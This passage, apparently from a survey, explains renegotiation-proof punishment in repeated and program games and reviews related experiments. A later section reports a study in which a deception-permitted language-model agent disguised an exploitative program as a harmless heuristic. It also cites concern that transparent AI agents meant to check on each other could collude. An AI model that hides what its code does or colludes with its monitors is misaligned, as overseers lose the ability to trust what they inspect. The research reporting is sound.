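Baliga and Evans show that when players can also make payments to each other, a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium always exists if they are patient and each has enough wealth in every round. This holds even in games that otherwise have no such equilibrium. Enough wealth means more than three times the largest payoff in the game, or more than 9 a round in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Patient players can then sustain any efficient division that gives each more than the minimax payoff.

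Fines alone cannot sustain cooperation. If the players kept cooperating after every offence and only fined the offender, a player could defect, earn 3 and refuse to pay in every round. Each player would therefore need at least 3 from the agreement to stay in it, but there are only 4 to share. So the victim must also stop cooperating for a time, as in penance, while the offender is fined.

All of this assumes that the players reach the deal. Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, model the talks. In each round, the players first negotiate, and can pay each other as part of the deal, and then choose their actions. If the talks fail, nobody pays, and the players follow a fallback for that round, which may depend on who cheated earlier. They negotiate again in the next round. If the talks succeed, the players choose the highest total payoff available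 and divide the gain over the fallback according to fixed bargaining shares.

The fallback has to be self-enforcing, but it does not have to be efficient. Miller and Watson think this is realistic because workers strike and firms lock them out even though both sides lose money.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, with equal bargaining shares and δ = 0.6, their construction makes a round of penance the fallback after player 1 cheats. If player 1 submitted, it would get −1 in that round and a bargain worth 5/3 from the next round on, for an average of 0.6. If it refused, it would get 0 in that round and a bargain worth 1 from the next round on, which also averages 0.6, so player 1 is just willing to submit. Player 2 would average 2.6 if player 1 submitted.

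The fallback is worth 3.2 in total, against 4 from immediate cooperation. The players split the difference of 0.8 equally, so player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. They resume cooperation at once, and player 1 makes a single payment of 2.5, worth 1 a round on average. The players never carry out the penance in the fallback, but it determines the size of the payment. That payment is large enough to deter cheating, which averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 from cooperating.

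When mutual defection is the fallback, the offender and victim bargain from the same position, so they split the gain from cooperating evenly and get 2 each, as they would have without the offense. Permanent defection therefore fails here too, but this time because it gives the victim no advantage in the bargaining.

The offender's share of the gain softens the punishment. Since cheating leads to a bargain worth 1, it is unprofitable only if 3(1 − δ) + δ ≤ 2, so cooperation now requires δ ≥ 1/2, compared with 1/3 for penance without payments. Miller and Watson find that in other games the division of bargaining power can greatly change the total that players achieve. Unlike the strong test, their equilibrium exists for every discount factor. But because its players always agree in the end, it explains the threat of a strike better than actual strikes. Miller and Watson expect actual breakdowns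 to need something more, such as overoptimism or private information.

A pardon can also fail because one player goes back on it. Farrell and Maskin describe a theory by Asheim in which either player may insist at any time on returning to the original agreement. Suppose that agreement calls for permanent defection and player 2 offers to forgive. Player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects, and player 2 then insists on the original terms. Player 1 has lost 1 and has no recourse, because those terms required player 2 to defect. A player who foresees this rejects the pardon. On this account, even permanent defection could deter, but only if the old agreement still binds players who have just agreed to drop it.

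### Talking after a defection

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested the theory in a two-period pricing game, where its prediction is starkest. Their subjects, 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University, played the game up to 20 times, with a new partner each time.

In the first period, the players earn 60 each if both choose a High price and 15 each if both choose Low. A player who undercuts a High price with a Medium one gets 114 and leaves the other with −24. If this period were played on its own, the only equilibrium would be for both to choose Low. In the second period, any pair of matching prices is an equilibrium, worth 120 each at High, 90 at Medium and 30 at Low.

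A player who cheats on an agreement to choose High gains 54. Moving from High to Medium in the second period reduces a player's payoff by only 30, so the threat has to be Low, which reduces it by 90. The victim's payoff also falls by 90, and the game has no equivalent of penance. As in Ray's two-round game, players who can talk before the second period should therefore choose High whatever happened in the first, and players who foresee this should cheat.

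Nobody could communicate in the first ten games, and by the tenth only 4 per cent of first-period choices were High. For the rest of the session, 64 subjects could chat freely before the first period, and another 76 could chat before each period.

When subjects could chat only at the start of each game, collusion jumped, declined until the seventeenth game and then recovered, with 72 per cent choosing High in the last game. When they could chat before both periods, collusion started high and never declined. Cooper and Kühn report in their online appendix that the two groups did not differ significantly in the first two games with chat, but that collusion was significantly higher with renewed chat in every later game. Their breakdowns of the data imply that subjects broke about three in ten agreements with chat only at the start, and about one in seven when they could talk again.

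This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but the theory was right that subjects who could chat again would punish offenders more lightly.

| | Chat before the first period only | Chat before both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Chose High in the second period after no cheating | 97% | 100% |
| Chose High in the second period after the other player cheated | 45% | 65% |

In the last five games the gap widened, to 39 per cent against 75 per cent. After one player had cheated, someone proposed in 89 per cent of conversations that both choose High, and 64 per cent of those pairs then did so. Explicit threats to play Low appeared in about 2 per cent of opening conversations when subjects knew they could talk again, compared with 14 per cent otherwise. One would expect this if subjects realised that such threats would not be carried out.

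On average, subjects earned more by cheating than by keeping the agreement. By the fifth and sixth games with renewed chat, the difference was 35, but most subjects still kept the agreement.

Cooper and Kühn think the explanation is that victims could tell offenders off. Of the subjects who were cheated, 73 per cent did so, often rudely. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". A rebuke doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, and both players can still earn 120 afterwards, so they have no reason to negotiate it away.

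Cooper and Kühn call it an educated guess that fear of rebuke kept subjects from cheating, and the evidence is suggestive but indirect. Of the 76 subjects, 56 were never rebuked, and they cheated on only 2 per cent of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on 49 per cent, and on 52 per cent after being rebuked, so rebukes did not reform the people who received them. The fear of rebuke may have deterred the rest, but comparing the two groups exaggerates its effect, because subjects had to cheat to be rebuked for it.

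Experiments that leave no room for rebukes give the theory more support. *Credible Communication and Cooperation* (Andersson and Wengström, 2012) also used a two-stage game, in which cooperation in the first stage depended on a threat to punish in the second. Messages sent before play increased cooperation, but the effect was significantly smaller when players could also communicate between the stages. Andersson and Wengström suggest that people find an early message less credible if they know they can talk again.

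Cooper and Kühn ran a follow-up in which subjects could send only set messages about prices. A second chance to communicate made little difference. This is weak evidence about renegotiation, because collusion with set messages was already collapsing without that second chance. In the original version, which let subjects attach a threat to their proposal, only 12 per cent chose High by the last game. Nine in ten of the explicit threats were to play Medium, which is too mild to make cheating unprofitable.

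Cooper and Kühn doubt that their main result would apply unchanged to companies. Managers may not regard breaking a price agreement as wrong, and may care more about their colleagues than about an angry rival. The mix of people also matters. Collusion lasted in the laboratory because the 20 subjects who were unmoved by rebukes were a minority.

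## Rewriting code before it runs and between rounds

In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, the victims of a broken agreement decided after the offence whether to punish it. In a program game, the players write that decision into code beforehand, so someone has to change the code to pardon an offence. Whether a punishment clause deters anyone depends on when the players can make changes. They might submit their programs only once, or submit new ones before each round of a repeated game. They might also have a revision window, when they have read each other's programs and can still rewrite their own before the programs run.

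Economists have studied revisable choices for decades. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) lists models in which players can revise an earlier choice at fixed times, at random times or at a cost. For code, *Conditional Recall* (2025) counts modification after inspection among the obstacles to program equilibrium. But nobody seems to have published an analysis of renegotiation-proof punishment in program games. In the closest work, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the programs themselves renegotiate as they run. The results below for match-or-defect programs are therefore new applications of Farrell and Maskin's definitions, not theorems from the literature. They use the same prisoner's dilemma as before, in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets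 −1.

### One final submission

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define the standard game, in which both players submit their programs once and simultaneously. If player 1 submits a program that always defects and player 2 submits the match-or-defect program, each player gets 0. Both would have gained from deleting the defect clause, but neither knew it would take effect until it had. Renegotiation requires the players to know about the offence while they can still act on it, which never happens in this game.

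Talking before they submit doesn't help player 1 either. Player 1 could announce a plan to defect whatever happens and ask player 2 for a more forgiving program. But player 2 can't get more than 0 against a program that always defects, and the match-or-defect program already secures that, so player 2 has no reason to agree. Since the announcement isn't binding, player 1 does better to submit the matching program and get 2.

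This argument assumes that each program reads the text that will run. Suppose instead that player 1 can swap programs after player 2's program has read the first one. Player 1 shows the match-or-defect program, player 2's program chooses to cooperate, and player 1 then swaps in a program that defects and gets 3. Player 2 can do the same, so both defect. The text that each program reads then carries no information about what the other will do. Duclaux and colleagues point out that players whose programs get no information about each other are in effect choosing actions in the original game, which here means mutual defection.

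Reading doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose a defecting program is mistaken for a match with probability m, while genuine matches are always recognized. The defector's expected payoff is then 3m, so the clause still deters defection as long as m is at most 2/3. Duclaux and colleagues study intermediate cases more generally by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. They don't welcome this result, because they have in mind AI agents that are supposed to check on each other, for which cooperation would be collusion.

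### Rewriting between rounds

Now suppose the players repeat the prisoner's dilemma and submit new programs before each round. The programs read each other and run, and nobody can change them until the round ends. Between rounds, the players can talk and rewrite their programs freely. They agree to submit match-or-defect programs in every round, whatever has happened before.

Neither player gains by departing from this agreement. A player who alone submits a different program gets at most 0 in that round instead of 2, and both players return to match-or-defect programs in later rounds regardless. The agreement is therefore subgame-perfect for every discount factor, including δ = 0, where players care only about the current round.

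It is also weakly renegotiation-proof. The players expect 2 each after every history, so no continuation is worse for both than another. Farrell and Maskin note that this is true whenever players repeat an equilibrium of the one-shot game and ignore the past. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the only one-shot equilibrium is mutual defection, so players who repeat it always defect. When programs can read each other, the one-shot game also has an equilibrium worth 2 each, and the same trivial argument shows that repeated cooperation is weakly renegotiation-proof.

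In the ordinary repeated game, punishment comes after the round in which a player cheats, so a pardoned cheater keeps the gain. In the program game, the clause operates in the same round as the offence, and the cheater gets 0. The players still pardon the offender when they meet again, by returning straight to cooperation, but the offender has no gain left to keep.

No outcome gives both players more than 2, so the agreement also passes Farrell and Maskin's strong test. It also passes Abreu and colleagues' test, which lets a player object to a low payoff if another agreement never leaves anyone so badly off. The agreement works even if the players know which round is the last. Match-or-defect programs are still an equilibrium in that round, so cooperation doesn't unravel from the end.

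The same construction works in other games. Any payoffs that Kalai and colleagues can support with commitment devices in a single game can also be supported in every round of a repeated game, because the players can choose the same devices again after every history. This removes the damage from renegotiation in several of the games discussed earlier.

| Game | With renegotiation, choosing actions | With renegotiation, choosing programs |
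|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2 each | Needs δ ≥ 1/3 | Any δ |
| Ray's two-round game | 3 each in both rounds | 4 each in both rounds |
| Modified stone-scissors-paper | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
| Price competition, equal split of the full profit | Fails the strong test if firms are patient | Passes the strong test at any δ |

In Ray's game, for example, each program plays A if the other matches it and C otherwise. A player who submits something else gets at most 1 instead of 4. In the price game, each program charges the collusive price if the other matches it and gives the product away otherwise, which leaves a deviating firm with no profit. In stone-scissors-paper, the devices run a joint lottery to decide who wins. The players can use that lottery every round, and they don't need to take turns or threaten each other across rounds.

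Players may still end up in a bad equilibrium. Two programs that always defect, resubmitted every round, also pass the weak test. They fail the strong test at every discount factor because players can always cooperate through match-or-defect programs. Kalai and colleagues cite Kalai (1981) and Kalai and Samet (1985), who found that when players use contracts over time, suitably refined equilibria converge to partially efficient outcomes. This gives some reason to think that repeated rewriting would lead players away from mutual defection.

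The result depends on each clause detecting an offence before the round is over. A program's behaviour might depend on data the other program cannot see, or its code might be so hard to read that m exceeds 2/3. In either case, the victim has to respond by submitting a different program in a later round. The ordinary theory then applies again, so the players need something like penance.

### A revision window

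Suppose instead that the players can read and change both programs before the programs run. Player 1 has submitted a program that always defects, player 2 has submitted the match-or-defect program, and both players can see that they will each get 0 if nothing changes. Assume for now that player 1's program stays as it is unless both players agree to change it.

Player 2 cannot gain by rewriting its own program alone, because it gets 0 if the program defects and −1 if it cooperates. To get more than 0, player 2 needs player 1's program to cooperate at least some of the time, which requires player 1's consent. Penance would give player 2 a payoff of 3 and player 1 a payoff of −1. In the repeated game, an offender accepts penance because refusing only prolongs the punishment. Here there is no later round, so player 1 refuses and keeps 0.

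A joint rewrite therefore has to give each player at least 0. The best one for player 1 is a lottery in which both players cooperate with probability 1/3 and player 1 defects alone with probability 2/3. Player 1's expected payoff is

(1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 3) = 8/3,

and player 2's is (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × −1) = 0. If the lottery favours player 2 in the same way, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 8/3. The players can also agree on anything in between, so the offender's payoff can be anywhere from 0 to 8/3.

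If the players have equal bargaining power, the natural agreement is mutual cooperation, worth 2 each. Player 1 then gets the same payoff as from keeping the original agreement, so the clause no longer gives player 1 a reason to prefer the match-or-defect program, though it gives no reason to avoid it either. This failure is milder than in the repeated game, where a pardoned cheater ends up better off, because here the players agree on the pardon before anyone has acted and player 1 has not yet gained anything from defecting.

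An offender with more bargaining power can do better. Suppose one player gets to make a final offer, which the other must accept or reject, and rejection leaves both with 0. Whoever makes the offer can claim 8/3 and leave the other with 0 or very slightly more. If the offender makes the final offer with probability q, and the punisher does so otherwise, the offender expects 8q/3. Deviation pays when

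8q/3 > 2, that is, when q > 3/4.

At q = 1/2 the offender expects only 4/3, so the clause deters even though the players have equal chances of making the offer. But this deterrent relies on a bad procedure, from which each player expects 4/3 when they could have 2 each. If they can talk before they learn who will make the final offer, both will settle for 2 each, which removes the deterrent. Both players prefer this settlement whenever q is between 1/4 and 3/4. When q is below 1/4, the punisher expects more than 2 from waiting and won't accept less in an early settlement. Any deal then leaves the offender with less than 2, so the clause still deters despite both kinds of talks.

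Deviation is more attractive if the players can pay each other. The player who makes the final offer can then propose mutual cooperation and demand the other's entire gain, for a payoff of 4. The offender's expected payoff is 4q, so deviation is profitable when q exceeds 1/2, compared with 3/4 without payments.

A window that might close unexpectedly has the opposite effect. Let r be the probability that the programs run before the players can rewrite them, in which case the offender gets 0. Without payments, the offender expects (1 − r) × 8q/3 and gains by deviating only if q(1 − r) > 3/4. Even an offender who is certain to make the final offer will not deviate if r is above 1/4. If the players would split the gain equally, the offender expects 2(1 − r), which is less than 2 for any r above 0, so even a small risk that nobody will have time to grant a pardon makes the clause a strict deterrent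 again, though a weak one when r is small.

### The last binding date

These calculations assume that player 1's program can change only if both players agree. Suppose instead that player 1 can also edit it alone, and that the talks fail with player 2's match-or-defect program still in place. Player 1 gets 0 by leaving the defecting program to run and 2 by submitting the matching program, so player 1 will submit the matching program. Player 2 can foresee this and so has no reason to accept a deal worth less than 2.

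What the offender can demand therefore depends on who could still change their code if the talks failed.

| Who can still rewrite alone after talks fail | Outcome without a deal | What a deal can give player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0 | 0 to 8/3 |
| Player 2 only | 0, 0 | 0 to 8/3 |
| Player 1 only | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Both, in one last simultaneous submission | Any program equilibrium | Depends on the equilibrium they expect |

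If both players can submit again, their earlier programs don't bind either of them, because payoffs depend only on the final programs and the earlier ones don't restrict what those can be. A player who submits a defecting program and can replace it without penalty has only proposed to defect. The other player may believe the proposal or ignore it, as the politician in Kivinen and Kuzmics's example may ignore the official's advice.

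In that case the players face the same game with one final submission, but at a later date. If they expect each other to submit match-or-defect programs then, a player who submits anything else gets 0 and has no further chance to negotiate. So the freedom to rewrite does not by itself make a punishment clause useless. Renegotiation undermines the clause when the players can no longer change their programs separately but can still change them jointly, because a player can then keep a defecting program in place and bargain over its removal.

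*A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, by Caruana and Einav, makes a similar point about announcements. In their model, players announce which action they will take when a fixed deadline arrives, and they can change their announcements as often as they like before then. If changes were free, the announcements would be cheap talk, so the model includes a switching cost that rises as the deadline approaches. A player becomes committed to an action once switching away from it would cost more than the player could gain.

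Their opening example has an incumbent firm and a firm that may enter its market. The payoffs are listed below, with the incumbent's first.

| | Enter | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Don't fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

The game lasts from time 0 to time 20, and a player who switches at time t loses t. The entrant would gain at most 3 by entering, so it would have to switch to entering before time 3. The incumbent could then switch to fighting, which would drive the entrant out and raise the incumbent's payoff from 5 to 10, so this response is worthwhile until time 5. The entrant would leave because leaving saves it 10, which makes leaving worthwhile until time 10. The entrant anticipates this and stays out from the start, so the incumbent gets 12 without ever preparing to fight.

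Neither firm could bring about this outcome by moving first. If the incumbent had to commit first, it would choose to fight and get 10. If the entrant committed first, it would enter, and the incumbent would accommodate and get 5. The incumbent does best when it still has time to use its threat but doesn't have to.

The same reasoning gives the date when the defecting program becomes binding. Player 1 gains 2 by replacing it with the matching program, so as long as a rewrite costs less than 2, player 1 will replace it if talks fail. The threat to leave it in place becomes credible only once a rewrite costs more than 2. A rewriting cost also restores strict deterrence in the early period, because a player who deviates and then returns to the agreement gets 2 minus the cost.

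Some program equilibria depend much more on who can edit last. In Kalai and colleagues' joint lottery, each player submits a number, and player 1 gets the better outcome if the fractional part of the sum is below 1/2. If player 2 has submitted 0.6 and player 1 can still edit, player 1 can guarantee a win by submitting 0.5, because the sum is then 1.1 and its fractional part is 0.1. The descriptions of the lottery still match, so the change triggers no punishment. If either player can edit after seeing the other's number, the last one to edit wins. Match-or-defect programs don't have this weakness, because neither player wants to change alone even after reading the other's program.

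### Revising actions instead of programs

Programs cope with revision better than simple actions do. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) analyses players who prepare actions in advance and then get random chances to revise them until a deadline. Each player can see what the other has prepared. Its companion paper, *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications* (Kamada and Kandori, 2019), starts with a version that has no deadline and the same payoffs used here.

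Two samurai guard a village that bandits will attack once. Each night, each samurai either stands guard at the gate (cooperation) or hides (defection), and each can see what the other does. The bandits come each night with probability p, and the samurai receive their payoffs only when the attack happens. A payoff one night later counts only if the attack has not yet happened, so the samurai discount it by δ(1 − p). Kamada and Kandori show that this one-off battle is mathematically the same as an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with that discount factor. If δ is 0.9, for example, the threat of permanent hiding after either samurai hides is enough to deter hiding as long as p is no more than about 0.63.

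Because of this equivalence, the samurai also face the problem of renegotiation, and the same solution works for them. As penance, the offender can stand guard alone for a night while the other hides.

A fixed deadline makes matters worse. Kamada and Kandori let players choose how much to cooperate, and work backwards from the deadline, at which each must choose the action that is best in a single game. The prisoner's dilemma used here fits their framework if a player who cooperates to a degree x, between 0 and 1, pays x and gives the other player 3x. If revision chances arrive at rate λ, the greatest sustainable level of cooperation grows with the time left before the deadline according to

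dx/dt = 3λx.

Cooperation has to start at x = 0 at the deadline, and something that grows in proportion to itself can't grow from 0. So x is always 0 and the players never cooperate, however long the window is. This holds at least for the kind of strategy that Kamada and Kandori study, in which any departure from the plan leads to defection from then on.

Cooperation becomes possible if the first small step involves almost no loss. With a benefit of x and a loss proportional to x², the equation has a constant on the right-hand side, and cooperation can rise steadily from 0. Players with a long enough window get about 74 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. Kamada and Kandori find a similar contrast among firms that revise their prices before a market opens. The firms can collude if their products differ, but not at all if they are identical.

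Prepared programs avoid this problem because the threat is written into them and works even at the last moment, when no time remains to revise an action in response. The players can submit match-or-defect programs at every revision chance up to the deadline, and whichever pair is in place at the end will cooperate. A player who switches to a defecting program gains nothing by doing it late, because the other program reads the final text and defects too.

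### Language models that rewrite their programs

Experiments on rewriting have mostly used language models, which can read an opponent's code and write a new program in response. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had pairs of agents write Python programs to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each pair played ten of these matches, called meta-rounds, and the agents could write new programs after each one. They ran each pairing ten times, using the open-weight model Kimi-K2. In each round, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

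Before writing a new program, each agent saw the full history and the opponent's previous program. When the new program ran, it also received the opponent's current code. Agents in this setup rewrote their programs between rounds, so match-or-defect clauses could in principle have sustained cooperation in every match.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, told others to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, and allowed the rest to mislead their opponents. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

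The agents' programs made the most use of the opponent's code in the first meta-round. This use then fell sharply in both games, even though the agents kept adapting to each other. A second language model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and classed only 9.9 per cent of the programs in meta-rounds 2 to 10 as developed independently. The agents were evidently reading their opponents' code between matches and writing programs that responded to the opponent's moves rather than to its code.

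In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler. Many agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. These programs responded to the opponent's moves instead of its code, which weakened deterrence somewhat. Against plain tit-for-tat, a program that always cooperates scores 30 points over ten rounds, while one that defects only in the last round scores 32, because tit-for-tat has no later round in which to respond. A program that read the opponent's code could have detected the planned defection and punished it in time.

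Rewriting between rounds lets an agent exploit a predictable opponent as well as return to an agreement. In its notes for the ninth meta-round of a Coin Game, one deceptive agent observed that its opponent's last program always moved greedily towards a coin and never reacted to the code it faced. The agent planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It also planned to disguise this calculation as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic", since the opponent would be able to read the code afterwards.

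These experiments provide evidence about unilateral revision but not about renegotiation, because the agents couldn't discuss a pending outcome or agree to change both programs. Agents could revise their programs between rounds, but they had no revision window. They couldn't change a program during a match, so any retaliation written into the code went ahead.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether models could write clauses that depend on code without copying a common text. They asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents, which had no chance to coordinate, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

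Accuracy in reading code matters too. The same researchers showed models programs from a library of prisoner's dilemma strategies, with comments and informative class names removed, and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right in 88 per cent of cases. A defector would need to be misread about two-thirds of the time to expect a profit, well above that model's 12 per cent error rate. However, nobody had designed those programs to fool a reader, as a player with something to hide would.

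*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses unilateral revision as a training method. While the opponent's code stays fixed, a language model repeatedly improves one player's code, using scores from play and automatic tests that check whether the code runs. The method worked in several coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. The players' interests largely coincide in such games, so the results provide little evidence about punishment.

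In the prisoner's dilemma, such a method could get stuck at mutual defection, because no program earns more than 0 against one that always defects. It could also escape by chance, since the match-or-defect program also earns 0 against a defecting program and a player loses nothing by switching to it. Once one player has switched, the other gains 2 by submitting the same program. A joint rewrite would switch both players directly.

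Two studies from 2026 compare arrangements for sustaining cooperation among language models, but neither allows renegotiation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without any such arrangement, all the models defected throughout. Contracts that imposed payments for particular actions, and mediators that acted for players who delegated to them, produced the most cooperation. Repeating the game was much less effective when partners changed.

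The mediator's full plan was public before the players decided whether to delegate, so no player could change the punishment after someone had declined. But in a repeated game, each player must decide after an offence whether to retaliate. The ranking fits the idea that fixed punishments deter better, but the arrangements differ in other ways, and payments under a contract can also compensate the victim. Tewolde and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for all four arrangements uses subgame perfection, which allows threats that both players would later want to drop.

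In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced programs with short documents in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally with a recipient or takes everything, and a language model decides which by reading both players' documents. Each player takes both roles. In a tournament of nine strategies, those that shared conditionally did best and the one that always took everything came last. Because a model interprets the documents, two strategies can recognise each other even when they are worded differently, but the model sometimes misreads them.

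Taking is a convenient punishment because the dictator profits from it. In Glass's utility units, taking raises the dictator's payoff from about 3.43 to 4.11 and lowers the recipient's from 3.43 to 0. A dictator who considered only that one decision would have no reason to pardon the recipient. But when two players take from each other, each gets a total of 4.11 across the two roles, compared with 6.87 if both had shared.

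Two of the three highest-scoring strategies were in this position. One, Cooperation coalition, takes from anyone who shares with exploiters, including players who share with everybody. The other, Chivalry, takes from anyone who would take from a player who always shares. Each strategy's rule therefore leads the other to punish it, and both would have gained from a joint rewrite that exempted each from the other's punishment. The strategies in the tournament were fixed, so their authors could not agree on one.

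## Clauses built to survive a joint rewrite

Unlike penance, many punishments hurt every player, so all the players would gain from a joint rewrite that removed them. A programmer can still protect a clause that imposes such a punishment, either by giving at least one player a reason to refuse the rewrite or by making the rewrite technically impossible. Most research on such protection concerns contracts and social norms, but programs can use the same methods.

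### Punishing the proposal

Before players can agree on a pardon, one of them has to propose it. Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, analyse agreements under which a player can lose by making that proposal. In their model, two players repeat a game, and after each round one of them may get a chance to propose a new continuation, which the other accepts or refuses. An agreement is contestable if it is an equilibrium in which players can propose any payoffs that some equilibrium of the repeated game would give them, and any accepted proposal takes effect in the next round, so the players can always change the agreement if both want to.

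Suppose that after someone cheats in the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect for two rounds and then return to cooperation. At δ = 0.5, this punishment is worth 0.5 to each player when it begins. It deters cheating because a cheater averages 1.75 instead of 2. But both players would prefer to return to cooperation at once and get 2 each, so the punishment is not weakly renegotiation-proof.

Suppose we add a rule that a player must do penance if the other player refuses their proposed pardon. The proposer cooperates for one round while the refuser defects, and a public lottery imposes a second such round with probability 0.4. Both players then resume cooperating.

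| | Proposer's continuation payoff | Other player's continuation payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody proposes a pardon | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The other player accepts a pardon | 2 | 2 |
| The other player refuses a pardon | 0.2 | 2.6 |

The other player will refuse a pardon, because refusing yields 2.6 and accepting yields only 2. Players can foresee this, so they won't propose one. Offering better terms doesn't help, since the other player would want at least 2.6, which would leave the proposer with at most 0.2. For the same reason, the players will not jointly cancel the penance that follows a refusal.

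Such a rule can protect a bad agreement as easily as a useful punishment. Two players who get 0.5 each in every round could stay there indefinitely, each afraid to suggest something better. Safronov and Strulovici compare this to harmful traditions, where people who propose abandoning them may lose status while those who defend them are rewarded.

How bad an agreement can get depends on how much the players' interests conflict. Player 1 can always propose the outcome that player 2 likes best among those that give both players at least their minimax payoffs. Player 2 can't get more by refusing, so player 1 is guaranteed their own payoff from that outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome gives player 2 8/3 and player 1 0, which player 1 could have secured anyway. Safronov and Strulovici's main theorem therefore implies that patient players can remain at any payoffs above 0, even 0.01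 each, however often they can make proposals.

The result is very different when both players prefer the same outcome. If they get 1 each by coordinating and 0 otherwise, nobody can be rewarded for refusing to coordinate, and with frequent proposals only the efficient outcome survives. Letting these players pay each other can make them worse off, because an agreement can then fine the player who proposes and give the money to the player who refuses.

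Proposals also have to be frequent for a player to benefit fully from being able to make them. Let m be a player's minimax payoff and g the payoff that the opponent's favourite outcome would leave them. If q is the rate at which chances to propose arrive, measured against the players' discounting, a patient player is sure of at least

m + (q/(2 + q)) × (g − m).

With m = 0 and g = 1, for example, this is 0.5 at q = 2 and 0.8 at q = 8.

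Two programs would need a shared record of proposed revisions to use this device in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If player 1 proposes a pardon and player 2 refuses, player 1's program has to cooperate while player 2's defects, as the penance requires. A revision that both owners sign replaces both programs.

The record must be hard to avoid. If the owners can agree on a pardon by telephone and then sign it at the same moment, neither program can determine who proposed it. Player 2 also has no reason to refuse by telephone, because an unrecorded refusal earns no reward.

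The proposer's program must also carry out its part of the penance. A player who submits a program that always defects, and who cannot be made to replace it, has no part to carry out. In a revision window before a single round, the match-or-defect program's owner would therefore get 0, not 2.6, by refusing a pardon. The device works better in repeated play, where a proposer who resists penance faces more of it.

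Whether a clause survives a joint rewrite also depends on what happens when talks fail. Miller and Watson assume that play after a disagreement doesn't depend on who proposed what, which rules out rewarding a player for refusing. In a later model with Strulovici, which Safronov (2025) describes in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, players who get a chance to talk always agree to cooperate efficiently, so wasteful punishments end the next time they talk. Safronov notes that this has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where players don't need wasteful punishments.

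### Rules about changing the rules

A clause that punishes proposals is itself part of the program, so the players could propose to delete it first and discuss the pardon afterwards. If they added a second clause against deleting the first, they could propose to delete that too. Judge Benjamin Cardozo described the problem in the American contract case *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration Co* (1919): "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other."

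No program can list a response to every possible revision. If there were n possible revisions, there would be 2ⁿ rules for deciding which of them to accept. Each of those rules could be proposed as a revision, so there would have to be at least 2ⁿ revisions, which is more than n. Safronov and Strulovici use Cantor's theorem to show that an infinite list fails for the same reason.

Their solution is to judge proposals by the payoffs they lead to. In the example, player 2 expects 2.6 from refusing, so player 2 refuses to delete the clause, or any clause that protects it, if the deletion would lead to a pardon worth 2. The regress stops because any revision, to any part of the program, that gives player 2 more than 2.6 leaves the proposer with less than 0.2.

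This is consistent with Cardozo's remark, since the players remain free to change every clause. They don't because one of them doesn't want to. A bare instruction never to accept revisions gives neither player a reason to refuse one, so they will delete the instruction if both would gain from doing so.

An outside authority can also stop the regress by refusing to recognise some changes. In *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered a licence to occupy an office that could be changed only in a signed document. As Abbott (2018) explains in *Case Comment*, the court held that this clause invalidated a later oral agreement. A rule like this makes proposals easier to record, but it doesn't prevent a pardon that both sides are willing to sign.

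### Punishments that benefit other players

If a rewrite needs everyone's consent, a third player who gains from a punishment can block a rewrite that would end it. But the others may need to offer that player only a little to agree. Suppose two players face permanent mutual defection, and a third gets 1 in every round that it continues. Returning to cooperation would give the first two a combined extra 4 per round, so they could give the third player more than 1 per round and still gain.

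The punishment is safer if the third player gains at the offender's expense. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, study a community in which pairs of players meet at random times and each chooses how much effort to put in for the other. Someone who cheats one partner can lose every partner's cooperation, so a larger community can support more effort. The danger is that the offender will persuade partners to cooperate again.

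Suppose, for example, that an effort of e lowers a player's payoff by e² and raises the partner's by e + e², so each gains e if both make the same effort. All future meetings with one partner are together worth as much as one meeting today. Two players alone can sustain an effort of at most 1, because the e² a player gives up today must not exceed its future gain of e. With 11 players who all see what everyone does, each has 10 partners to lose, so the limit rises to 10.

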